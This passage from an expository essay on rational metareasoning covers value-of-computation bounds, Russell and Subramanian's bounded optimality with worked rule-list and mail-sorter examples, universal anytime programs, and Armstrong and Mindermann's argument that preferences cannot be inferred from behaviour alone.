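Hay and colleagues prove that the average amount of thinking under the best policy has a limit:

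E[N] ≤ (1/c)(E[max_i U_i] − max_i μ_i).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent would gain by learning exactly what every action is worth. If the two computations reveal everything about B, this value is 0.0125. Dividing it by the cost of 0.005 gives an upper bound of 2.5 on the average number of computations, and the best policy uses 1.5 on average.

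No similar limit holds on every occasion, because a rational agent can sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give an example. One action succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate this second action as often as it likes. Only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures affects its belief, because a success and a failure cancel out.

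Suppose that each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005 and that a success is worth 1. The best policy then continues until successes or failures lead by two. Perfect information would be worth about 0.083 on average, so an agent whose simulations are still tied after 20 attempts has lost more utility (0.10) than it could have expected to gain. But it can't recover that loss, and it faces the same decision as at the start, so it should continue. Any two simulations that start from a tie end in another tie with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give ⅓), so the chance of 20 simulations without a decision is about 1 in 3,300. The probability of continuing forever is zero, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough.

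The result changes if the agent starts with a different belief. If it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate after s successes in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Each new simulation tends to move the estimate less than earlier ones did, so further simulation must eventually stop being worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. When c is 0.005, the limit is 47. A long deliberation is therefore not enough to show that an agent was irrational, since fifty simulations would be too many with this starting belief but could be the right number with the earlier one.

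Two more theorems limit how the one-step policy can go wrong. Whenever it would continue computing, so would the best policy, so the one-step policy may stop too early but never continues too long. If it would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could reach from there, then stopping is the best choice. The second theorem doesn't apply to the example with two computations, because the one-step policy stops at the start but would continue after good news.

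### Choosing what to think about

An agent can also think for a reasonable time about the wrong thing. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between three actions. Action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent already knows the value of action 3. It can find out exactly what action 1 or action 2 is worth, but loses 0.2 from its payoff for each one it checks.

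If action 3 is worth 0, the agent should investigate action 1 first. Action 2 looks best, with an average value of 1, and even its worst value beats action 3, so learning about action 2 alone wouldn't change the choice. The best plan that starts with action 1 gains 0.05, compared with 0.0125 for the best plan that starts with action 2. If action 3 is worth 1, the agent should start with action 2, because action 3 is a good replacement if action 2 turns out badly. The best plan that starts with action 2 then gains 0.2, compared with 0.1375 for the best plan that starts with action 1. Which action to investigate first therefore depends on the other actions available, so the agent can't give each action a fixed score and always investigate the highest.

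This distinguishes metareasoning from bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Every pull costs money, so good bandit algorithms tend to avoid machines that look bad. A simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated action is good or bad. Bandit algorithms also have no rule for stopping, because they were designed for endless play. Even so, many programs for the board game Go used UCT to choose their simulations, a method that applies a bandit algorithm called UCB1 throughout the search tree.

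Hay and colleagues compared several policies on problems with 25 actions whose success rates were unknown. They scored each policy by how far its chosen action fell short of the best one, plus a penalty for each simulation it ran. Their "blinkered" policy clearly performed best. It considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time, so it would solve the example in which B starts at 0.35. The one-step policy stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, which suggests it was also simulating the wrong actions.

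Hay and colleagues then tested the approach in 9×9 Go, using a modified version of the program Pachi. The new version chose which of its own moves to simulate by estimating the value of information, and used ordinary UCT deeper in the tree. When the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, it moved and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Its advantage was greatest with medium simulation budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was small, and the saved simulations were worth little later on when it was large. The opponent was strong, but it was not Pachi's best engine, and Hay and colleagues had no better method than UCT for the deeper parts of the tree.

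### The regress objection

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the first example, thinking has a net value of 0.025 when 0.10 is deducted for the time it takes. If working out whether to think takes time worth 0.05, the agent has already lost more than it can gain by thinking. Deciding whether to work that out also takes time, so the same problem arises at every further level.

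Savage's worry about the bettor and the digit of π was of this kind. Solving the metalevel problem exactly can be as hard as solving the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for three such metalevel problems and lists "meta-metareasoning" as a direction for future research. Adding levels doesn't end the regress, because the top level always uses some time that no level above it controls.

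The objection is more serious for an agent that tries to follow the standard than for someone who applies it from outside. An evaluator with plenty of time can work out afterwards whether a computation was worth running. But a fair evaluator must also count the time the agent would have needed to make that judgment. If working out that a computation was useless would have taken longer than running it, the agent did nothing wrong by running it.

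One reply is that the metalevel estimates can be rough, as long as they take little computation compared with the computations they control. Russell and Wefald's theorems allow MGSS* to keep this overhead low, and the tests for irrelevant positions rule out many expansions without a full calculation. Russell also stores some of the probability distributions in tables and replaces a difficult integral with a simpler approximation. The program does not check whether these shortcuts are optimal. The evidence for them is that it plays well while searching far fewer positions. Frank's point about running time therefore matters here too, because the reply would fail if the overhead had used up the time saved by searching less.

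A designer can also work out a policy in advance, or let the agent learn one from experience. Hay and colleagues set the stopping threshold in their Go program through calibration games, so during play the program only has to compare its estimate with a constant. Russell suggests learning the value of some types of computation by observing how much they improve decisions, although this requires a good understanding of which features of the situation matter. Some researchers now use the value of computation as a training reward for language models. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* argues that natural selection may have favoured human reasoning processes that lead to good choices with little time and effort. That would explain how people could reason well without calculating the value of each thought, but whether they reason near-optimally is an empirical question.

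A fixed policy ends the regress because most of the metalevel work happens before the decision. But it will get some decisions wrong, as the Go program's threshold did when the program had few simulations. Russell and Subramanian objected to Good's type II rationality because it judges each decision separately and so counts these as errors.

Horvitz and Breese accept that metareasoning uses resources and ask how much of it an agent should do. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), they study how to divide limited resources between planning a solution and carrying it out. Suppose a program has 10 seconds and works at 1 unit per second. Each second of planning adds 1 to its speed but leaves one second less for the work. After m seconds of planning, it can complete (1 + m)(10 − m) units. With no planning it completes 10 units, and with 4.5 seconds of planning it completes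 30.25, the maximum. With 9 seconds of planning, it again completes only 10.

Someone still has to calculate the 4.5 seconds, which requires knowing how much planning helps. Horvitz and Breese therefore look for relationships typical of large classes of problems, so that one analysis can serve many decisions. In related work, Shekhar and Dutta used the trade-off between planning and execution to speed up database queries. If the problems are similar enough, the regress is harmless in practice, but this doesn't prove that a particular agent has divided its time perfectly on an unfamiliar problem.

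### Thinking too long, too briefly or about the wrong thing

By this standard, an agent is irrational if it computes when no available sequence of computations is worth the time it takes, as the chess program did when it searched until its time ran out. It is also irrational if it acts while a worthwhile sequence is still available. In the example with two computations, an agent that takes A without investigating B makes this mistake, even though its estimates of both actions are correct. An agent that stops at a sensible time may still have used its time badly, for example by expanding irrelevant positions in Othello.

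Deliberation should be judged by what the agent could estimate when it chose each computation. The quality of the final action doesn't settle whether the agent deliberated well, because good or bad luck can also affect the result.

Many programs, such as alpha-beta search to a fixed depth, never estimate what another step of computation would be worth, so an evaluator has to decide what the program could have known. Suppose an agent investigates B in a thousand similar decisions, loses 0.10 each time by doing so, and always finds that B is worth 0.15. The first investigation was rational if the agent had good reason to think B had an even chance of being worth 0.75. By the thousandth, it could have learned from its earlier results that investigating was a waste, provided it had enough memory to store them and would lose less than 0.10 by consulting them.

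## The view that programs should be judged: bounded optimality

The designer of a chess computer chooses only its program, which then produces every computation and move. Russell and Subramanian base their argument for bounded optimality on this fact. A standard for single actions or deliberations can require behaviour that no program on the machine would produce, and then the designer can't meet it. If we compare whole programs instead, the best is always one the designer could have installed.

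### The best program for a machine

Each machine M has a finite language L_M, which is the set of all programs it can run. Running program l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). The feasible agent functions are the ones that some program produces:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}.

The value of a program, V(l, M, E), is the value of the agent function it produces. The agent function includes the null actions the machine performs while it is computing, so slow thinking lowers V without the separate time penalty that the formula for the value of a computation needed.

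A bounded optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E).

Unlike the formula for f_opt, this one takes the maximum only over the programs that M can run.

Because L_M is finite, at least one program in it must be the best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Its 2²⁶ bits can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it. This answers the objection that perfect rationality requires the impossible, because some program on the machine always meets the new standard, even if nobody can find it.

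The definition also separates a program's faults from those of its hardware. In the earlier comparison of two chess programs, A is bounded optimal because no program could have done better on its old laptop. B is the stronger player but is not bounded optimal.

A limit on the machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium for unlimited players is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which the machines essentially cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regard this as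 a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. The cooperating machines earn more than two unlimited players would, even though their cooperation would be a mistake by the standard of an unlimited player.

### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much simpler machine than a chess computer. Its programs are lists of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time to run and recommends an action, and a rule's quality is the average reward for following its recommendation. The machine runs the rules in order until the deadline arrives or the list ends, then takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has finished.

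The tasks come in separate episodes, like letters arriving at a mail sorter. Each episode ends with an action, and the next starts afresh in a randomly chosen situation. A program that does better per episode on average therefore does better overall, so the designer can treat each episode as a separate problem.

In their example there are three rules:

- r₁ has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
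- r₂ has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r₃ has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The machine receives no advance notice of when that will be, but it gets a signal when the deadline arrives and can immediately act on the best result so far.

The value of a program s is

V(s) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ ≤ deadline < Tᵢ₊₁) × Qᵢ,

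where Tᵢ is the time at which the machine finishes the i-th rule on the list and Qᵢ is the highest quality among the first i rules. After the last rule, the interval has no upper end.

The program r₁r₂ finishes r₁ after 2 seconds and r₂ after 7. With probability 0.2, the deadline comes before 2 seconds and the agent has no answer. With probability 0.5, it comes between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent uses r₁, which has quality 0.2. With probability 0.3, it comes later and the agent uses r₂, which has quality 0.5. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we plot the quality of the available answer against time, we get a rising staircase. When every deadline is equally likely, a program's value is proportional to the area under its staircase.

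Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best program that runs its rules in increasing order of quality. With three rules, that leaves seven programs to compare, not counting the one that does nothing.

| Program | Rules finish at (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
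| r₁r₂r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

The program r₃ contains the best rule, but 70% of the time the deadline comes before the rule finishes. Russell and Subramanian name r₁r₂ as a bounded optimal program, and three others in the table tie with it. Two of these include r₃ but never finish it before the last possible deadline, so r₃ makes no difference.

r₁r₂ and r₂ tie even though they behave differently. If the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, r₁r₂ has a poor answer and r₂ has none. If it falls between 5 and 7 seconds, r₂ has the better answer. Each advantage is worth 0.06 on average, so they cancel out. Two agents on the same machine can therefore act differently half the time without either being irrational by this standard.

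### When the best program takes a worse action

Suppose the deadline falls at 8 seconds. The best program, r₁r₂, has finished r₂ by then, so it takes an action with a quality of 0.5. If the machine had run r₃, an inferior program, from the start, it would have finished at 7 seconds and taken a better action, with a quality of 0.7.

It is hard to call this action irrational. When the deadline came, the agent had only the results of r₁ and r₂, and it used the better one. Starting with r₁ instead of r₃ was unlucky rather than mistaken, because starting with r₃ is worse on average and nothing at that point suggested that the deadline would be late.

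We can measure how much of the shortfall comes from this kind of bad luck. An agent that always knew the deadline could run the best rule that fits and would average 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. An agent that needed no time to compute could follow r₃'s recommendation immediately and would average at least 0.7. The best program averages 0.25, and no other choice of rules would raise that. It loses 0.12 because it doesn't know the deadline and at least another 0.33 because the machine is slow.

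A critic has a stronger case when the agent ignores information it could have used. Suppose each task comes with a label showing its deadline, and the machine can also run programs that read the label. If reading takes 1 second, a program that reads the label and then runs the best rule that can still finish in time averages 0.30. The program r₁r₂ is then no longer optimal, and we can fairly criticize it for ignoring the label.

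If reading takes 2 seconds, however, the average drops to 0.23, and the best programs never read the label. On a task with a 9.5-second deadline, a program that read the label would have time for r₃ and achieve 0.7, while r₁r₂ achieves 0.5. An unlimited reasoner would use the label. But the machine can't tell which labels are worth reading until it has read them, so a program that reads this one also reads the others, and loses more than it gains.

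Russell and Subramanian compare this with the difference between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies and approves of an act if it follows the best one. They note that philosophers moved towards rules because of conflicts between what is rational for an individual and for society, not because the best act is hard to compute. Some philosophers did consider the limits of the people who follow the rules. Russell and Subramanian cite Richard Brandt's 1953 work on moral rules that people of average intelligence can understand and use.

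A common objection to rule utilitarianism, that it makes no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good, does not carry over to programs. If we add an exception to the rule for each such case, the rule ends up requiring people to do whatever is best each time, and rule utilitarianism no longer differs from act utilitarianism. But "Run r₁ and r₂, except when r₃ would do better" is a program only if it includes a way to recognise the exceptions, and the time this takes counts against it. The comparison already includes every such program that the machine can run, so if one of them did better than r₁r₂, r₁r₂ would not be optimal.

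Russell and Subramanian count Daniel Dennett's lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986) among the philosophical proposals close to their own. Dennett begins with John Stuart Mill's answer to people who complained that there is no time to calculate an act's effects on general happiness before acting. Mill replied that sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables of star positions, "ready calculated", and that people likewise have moral rules prepared in advance.

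Dennett objects that nobody has ever calculated a moral almanac. He imagines a weather office whose perfect method for predicting tomorrow's weather takes a month to run on a bank of supercomputers. The staff admire the method but make their daily forecasts by looking at maps, applying their favourite sayings and taking a vote. Dennett thinks ethics is in a worse position, because it doesn't even have an agreed background theory, and people have guessed at their rules of thumb instead of deriving them.

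He also doubts that ethics can use the shortcuts that chess programs use. A chess game ends in a definite result, so we can work backwards from it to value earlier positions, but life has no such result. His example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. We still can't say whether it was good or bad overall, because we don't know what all its effects will be.

Bounded optimality is hard to apply wherever nobody can score the outcomes. When a designer can count correctly sorted letters or points in a chess tournament, it is clear what it means for one program to be better than another. Without a settled V, the formula for l_opt is still well defined in principle, but nobody can use it to choose between programs. Russell and Subramanian do agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. They report that he reaches this conclusion when discussing how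 a philosophy department admits PhD students, and they expect the same of the best programs.

### Known deadlines, steady costs and random deadlines

The best program depends on how time affects utility. Russell and Subramanian solve three cases for machines that run lists of rules.

With a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the designer should choose r₃, and if it is always at 6 seconds, r₂. Running a weaker rule first would waste time, since the machine would discard its answer.

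When each second has a fixed cost c, as when you keep a taxi waiting, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. If c is 0.05, the three rules are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so r₃ is best. If c is more than 0.1, none of them is worth running. Russell and Subramanian treat the fixed cost as an approximation for short periods, because utility can't keep falling forever.

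With a random deadline, the best program may need a list of several rules, ordered from quick, poor ones to slow, good ones, so that it has an answer if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best list of rules for any deadline distribution by building it up from the best shorter lists.

Their method relies on the signal that announces the deadline. Without the signal, an agent that keeps thinking may improve its answer but also risks giving it too late. They leave this case unsolved and compare it to that of a researcher who must decide whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk having someone else publish first.

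Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, used random deadlines to train a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They cut off the model's thinking after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and made it answer from what it had written so far. The training rewarded average accuracy over these cut-offs. If the cut-offs are weighted equally, this average is the area under the staircase again, with tokens in place of seconds.

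They trained a small model on about 40,000 maths problems. It was more accurate at every length of thinking than the same model trained with GRPO, a standard method that scores only the final answer. The version that gave all four cut-offs equal weight did best when the model had little time to think, as we would expect if early deadlines reward quick answers. But a version that trained only for the longest cut-off also beat GRPO at every length, so some of the improvement came from changes to the training method other than the random deadlines.

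*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises this approach for using the same distribution of cut-offs throughout training, even as the model improves. Changing it may well help a model learn. But under bounded optimality, the deadlines are part of the task environment, so an evaluator should score the finished model on the deadlines its users will impose.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated mail sorter. A real machine, built by Bernhard Boser and colleagues, read addresses with a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian asked whether a sequence of networks on the same hardware would do better.

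A letter scores 1 in the correct bin and 0 in a wrong one. The simulated machine can also send a letter to a reject bin for a score of at least 0. It receives a signal when the next letter arrives and responds with its best answer so far, so it never jams.

There were 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network that runs for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Accuracy is then 59% after 1 second, 93% after 3 seconds and 99% after 5, so most of the possible improvement comes in the first few seconds.

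They compared four programs:

- the bounded optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose running time equals the average time between letters, which they call the 50% rule
- the network that finishes before the next letter arrives in 90% of cases.

Every program could fall back on rejecting the letter if no network had finished.

Both the bounded optimal sequence and the best single network achieved the most utility per second at around 6 letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better. Russell and Subramanian stress that this gain needs no extra computing resources. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because a short network had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early. When letters arrived every 1 to 4 seconds, running a few short networks was better than running one longer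 one.

The two simpler ways of choosing a network each worked only at some arrival rates. The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived every 3 seconds or faster, but matched the best single network at slower rates. The 50% rule matched it only when letters arrived every 2 seconds or faster, and did far worse when the average gap exceeded 5 seconds. A designer who picked either rule because it sounded sensible could easily end up with a poor program.

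Another test kept the average gap at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. The sequence performed about equally well throughout, and its advantage over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in an unpredictable environment should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

The 7% depends on an assumed accuracy curve and assumed arrival times, so it doesn't predict how much a real post office would gain. The proof of optimality covers only sequences of these 40 networks, not a program that inspects the handwriting before choosing which network to run. The designer also has to know how fast and accurate each network is, although Russell and Subramanian show that estimates learned from experience can come close.

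In the simulation, the single network falls short of bounded optimality because another program on the same chip would achieve more. This is true even though the network sorts most letters well and someone watching it work might find nothing wrong.

### A sound design on a slow machine

Strict bounded optimality is so demanding that a program may fail it by wasting a single instruction, if the lost time ever affects the score. Russell and Subramanian point out that computer scientists faced the same problem when they compared algorithms. A sorting method whose running time grows like n log n, where n is the number of items, is a real advance over one whose time grows like n², but replacing one multiplication with a slightly faster operation is not.

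They therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its simpler form, a program l has this property if there is a number k such that, for every rival program l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E).

Here kM is machine M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. The same k must hold for every rival program. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that meets this condition as "basically along the right lines".

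This version uses average scores. The version that they mostly work with considers the worst case, and compares programs on harder and harder environments:

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for all n > n₀.

V* is the program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n, and the condition applies only above some complexity n₀. The number k must stay the same as n grows.

Suppose, for example, that a program has to sort a list, and its score falls with the time it takes. A program that needs three times as many steps as the best method at every length is asymptotically bounded optimal, with k = 3. A program that takes n² steps fails the test if a rival takes n log₂ n. It would need a machine about 100 times faster to match the rival on a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster on a million, so no fixed k is enough. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for tasks of this kind, asymptotic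 bounded optimality is the same as the usual notion of an optimal algorithm.

Giving the program k times as long on the same machine would work for sorting, but many of the programs in question decide for themselves when to stop. A chess program that always moves after three minutes would benefit from a faster processor but not from a longer time limit.

This standard is more lenient than strict bounded optimality. If a program is not bounded optimal but would match every rival on a machine three times faster, its design is sound and the machine is too slow. If no constant speed-up would be enough, the design is at fault, and faster hardware only postpones the problem.

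This verdict is only informative if k is fairly small. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that has the property "unless k were enormous". The chess program that searches to the end of the game would need an enormous k, and blaming its slow machine would be a poor excuse. The worst-case version partly guards against this because k can't grow with the difficulty of the task, but an evaluator should still report k.

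Recent work on agents built from language models makes a similar separation. These agents consist of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools and calls the model repeatedly. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) holds the model fixed and measures the resources the harness uses, such as model calls and memory operations. Two agents with the same model can solve the same tasks, but the number of calls they need can grow at different rates as the tasks get larger. If we treat the model as part of the machine and the harness as the program, the harness whose calls grow more slowly has the better design. Where time affects the score, giving the other harness a model that runs a fixed number of times faster would not make up the difference on large enough tasks.

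### One program for every deadline

A program that is bounded optimal for one kind of deadline may be bad for another. In the example with three rules, r₁r₂ is optimal for a random deadline but not for a known deadline at 8 seconds. A designer who doesn't know what the time pressure will be can't use the results above to choose a program.

Russell and Subramanian solve this problem with a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded optimal whatever the time pressure, as long as the ranking of the actions themselves doesn't change. It uses a construction by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. The designer finds the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the universal program runs these one after another.

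None of the three rules fits into 1 second. The best choice for both 2 and 4 seconds is r₁, and for 8 seconds it is r₃. The universal program therefore runs r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃. Running r₁ twice achieves nothing, but it is harmless once the machine is fast enough.

On the original machine, r₃ would finish after 11 seconds, later than any possible deadline, so the universal program only ever uses r₁. Its value is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for r₁r₂. On a machine four times faster, r₁ first finishes after half a second and r₃ after 2.75 seconds. The universal program then has an answer at every moment at least as good as r₁r₂ has on the original machine, and its value is about 0.55.

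The universal program is irrational on the original machine by the strict standard, since six of the seven programs in the table would do better, but its design is sound by the weaker standard. In this example, a machine about a third faster would be enough to raise its average to 0.25. Russell and Subramanian can guarantee that a factor of four is enough for every deadline, provided that each part of the universal program is optimal for its own deadline. If the parts are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is larger.

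They also built a universal mail sorter. On a machine four times faster, it had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialised programs had on the original machine, at every arrival rate they tried. This confirms the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the universal program would do better on equal hardware. A designer who knows how often letters arrive should still use the specialised program.

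The factor of four comes from restarting. Suppose a procedure runs for 1 second, then starts from scratch each time for runs of 2, 4 and 8 seconds. These runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the deadline falls just before 15 seconds, the longest finished run took 4 seconds, although a program that knew the deadline could have used almost all 15. As the runs get longer, the ratio of available time to the longest finished run approaches four.

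When the deadline is unknown, no schedule can guarantee a better ratio than one that doubles each time, as Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*. Under very mild assumptions, only these doubling schedules achieve that ratio, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

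Knowing something about the deadline can reduce the factor. If the program has a correct prediction, it can time its runs so that one finishes exactly at the deadline. That run takes up half the total time, so the factor falls to two. But if the deadline comes slightly earlier than predicted, the run is unfinished and the factor is close to four again. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a program that knows the probabilities of different deadlines, as r₁r₂'s designer does, can always reduce the factor to about 2.77 on average while keeping the guarantee of four.

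These figures apply to procedures that must start over whenever they get more time. A reasoning model can instead give an answer from its unfinished thinking, then continue from the same point if nobody needs the answer yet. Qi and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their method. A program built on such a model can therefore prepare for an unknown deadline without repeating earlier work.

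The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops then. If each second of delay instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, no signal comes, and the right time to stop depends on that amount. Russell and Subramanian therefore have the program stop as soon as it reaches an aspiration level, equal to the quality that the specialised program would have reached by the time it acted. This is Herbert Simon's satisficing, except that the designer has to calculate the level from the best program for the task.

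## The view that "irrational" describes the evaluator's model

An evaluator who calls a program irrational may have assumed the wrong machine, tasks or utility function. Sceptics go further and argue that any behaviour is optimal for some choice of machine, tasks and utility function. On their view, "irrational" only means that a system doesn't fit the evaluator's model of it.

### Every program is optimal on some machine

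Any program l is bounded optimal on a machine that can run only l, whatever the tasks and the utility function, because there is no other program to compare it with. For example, the chess program that searches until its time runs out and a program that resigns on the first move are each bounded optimal on a chip with only that program built into its circuits.

A machine invented for one program looks like a cheat, but milder versions of the argument sound like ordinary explanations. In the example with three rules and an unknown deadline, the program that runs only r₃ has a value of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the best programs. Any one of these changes would make it optimal:

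- The machine can't run r₂. The remaining programs are r₁, with a value of 0.16, and r₃ and r₁r₃, with 0.21 each.
- The deadline always falls at 8 seconds, so r₃ always finishes.
- Answers with a quality below 0.7 are useless. Then r₃ still scores 0.21, r₁r₃ scores 0.07 and every other program scores nothing.

An observer who only sees the machine run r₃ can't tell whether one of these is true or the designer chose badly.

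Some philosophers accept this conclusion for people. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, counts any psychological factor that impairs performance on a task as a constraint. Every agent is then "resource-rational", meaning it does as well as its constraints allow. Fleig-Goldstein grants that nothing could falsify this assumption but regards that as an advantage. Researchers can stop asking whether an agent is rational and instead ask which constraints it is optimal under.

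The triviality argument fails if the evaluator specifies the machine before looking at the program. A personal computer can run many chess programs, and whether one of them would score more points than the exhaustive search is a fact about the computer and the tournament. This reply is much weaker when the evaluator is judging a person, because nobody has a list of the programs a brain can run.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

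Even an evaluator who knows the machine may be wrong about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't correct this mistake. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches people and works out what they want. Human errors are often systematic, but most methods of this kind assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips, so they will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

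The system therefore has to infer the person's reward function R and planner p together. The reward function scores the available actions in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and limits. The behaviour is a policy π, an agent function that gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

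The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes p(R) = π. A planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a chess program faces two positions. In the first, it can capture an undefended queen, worth 9 points in the usual count, and it does. In the second, it can sacrifice a knight, worth 3, to win a queen several moves later, for a net gain of 6, but it plays a quiet move that gains nothing. At least five accounts fit this behaviour exactly. The last two columns show how far the program falls short of its supposed goal.

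| Supposed goal | How the program chooses | Shortfall, first position | Shortfall, second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain material | Looks two moves ahead and picks the best result | 0 | 6 |
| Lose material | Looks two moves ahead and picks the worst result for its goal | 9 | 0 |
| Play exactly these moves (1 point each) | Picks the highest reward | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid exactly these moves (−1 point each) | Picks the lowest reward | 1 | 1 |
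| None: every move scores 0 | Plays these moves regardless | 0 | 0 |

If the program's goal is to gain material, missing the sacrifice was a mistake. If its goal is to lose material, missing the sacrifice was correct and capturing the queen was the mistake. If its goal is to play exactly the moves it plays, it is perfectly rational. The verdict changes with the goal, although the program's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

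Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle whether the program is trying to gain material or lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest description of a policy takes 1,000 bits. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function needs at least about 1,000 bits too, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The last three accounts in the table are always close to this minimum, because a rule like "reward whatever the policy does, and pick the highest reward" adds only a few bits to the policy. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second row, also adds only a few bits, so the reversed account is nearly as simple as the original.

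For the chess program, the sensible account is about as short as the alternatives, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favor any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people the sensible account is longer than the alternatives, so a preference for simplicity would rule it out. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is in each situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

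Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their case mostly qualitative. The formal results also depend on the programming language used to measure an account's length, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs. That seems fair, because a language designed to favour one account has that account built in.

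If a system that tries to help people based on their behaviour can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible behaviour by at least half the maximum possible amount. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

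The theorem applies when we claim that a system has failed by the standard of its own goals. It doesn't apply in Russell and Subramanian's framework, where the utility function belongs to the designer. If the designer wants tournament points and a stronger program could run on the same computer, this one isn't bounded optimal, whichever row of the table is correct. But we need the first kind of claim to explain people's mistakes, since people have no designer to consult, and to predict how an AI system will behave in new circumstances.

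### Resource-rational analysis and its spare parts

In psychology, researchers have turned bounded optimality into a method for explaining human thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from Russell and Subramanian's definition and replace the machine with a brain. For a single decision, the best heuristic h for brain B is

h* = argmax_{h ∈ H_B} (E[u(result)] − E[cost]).

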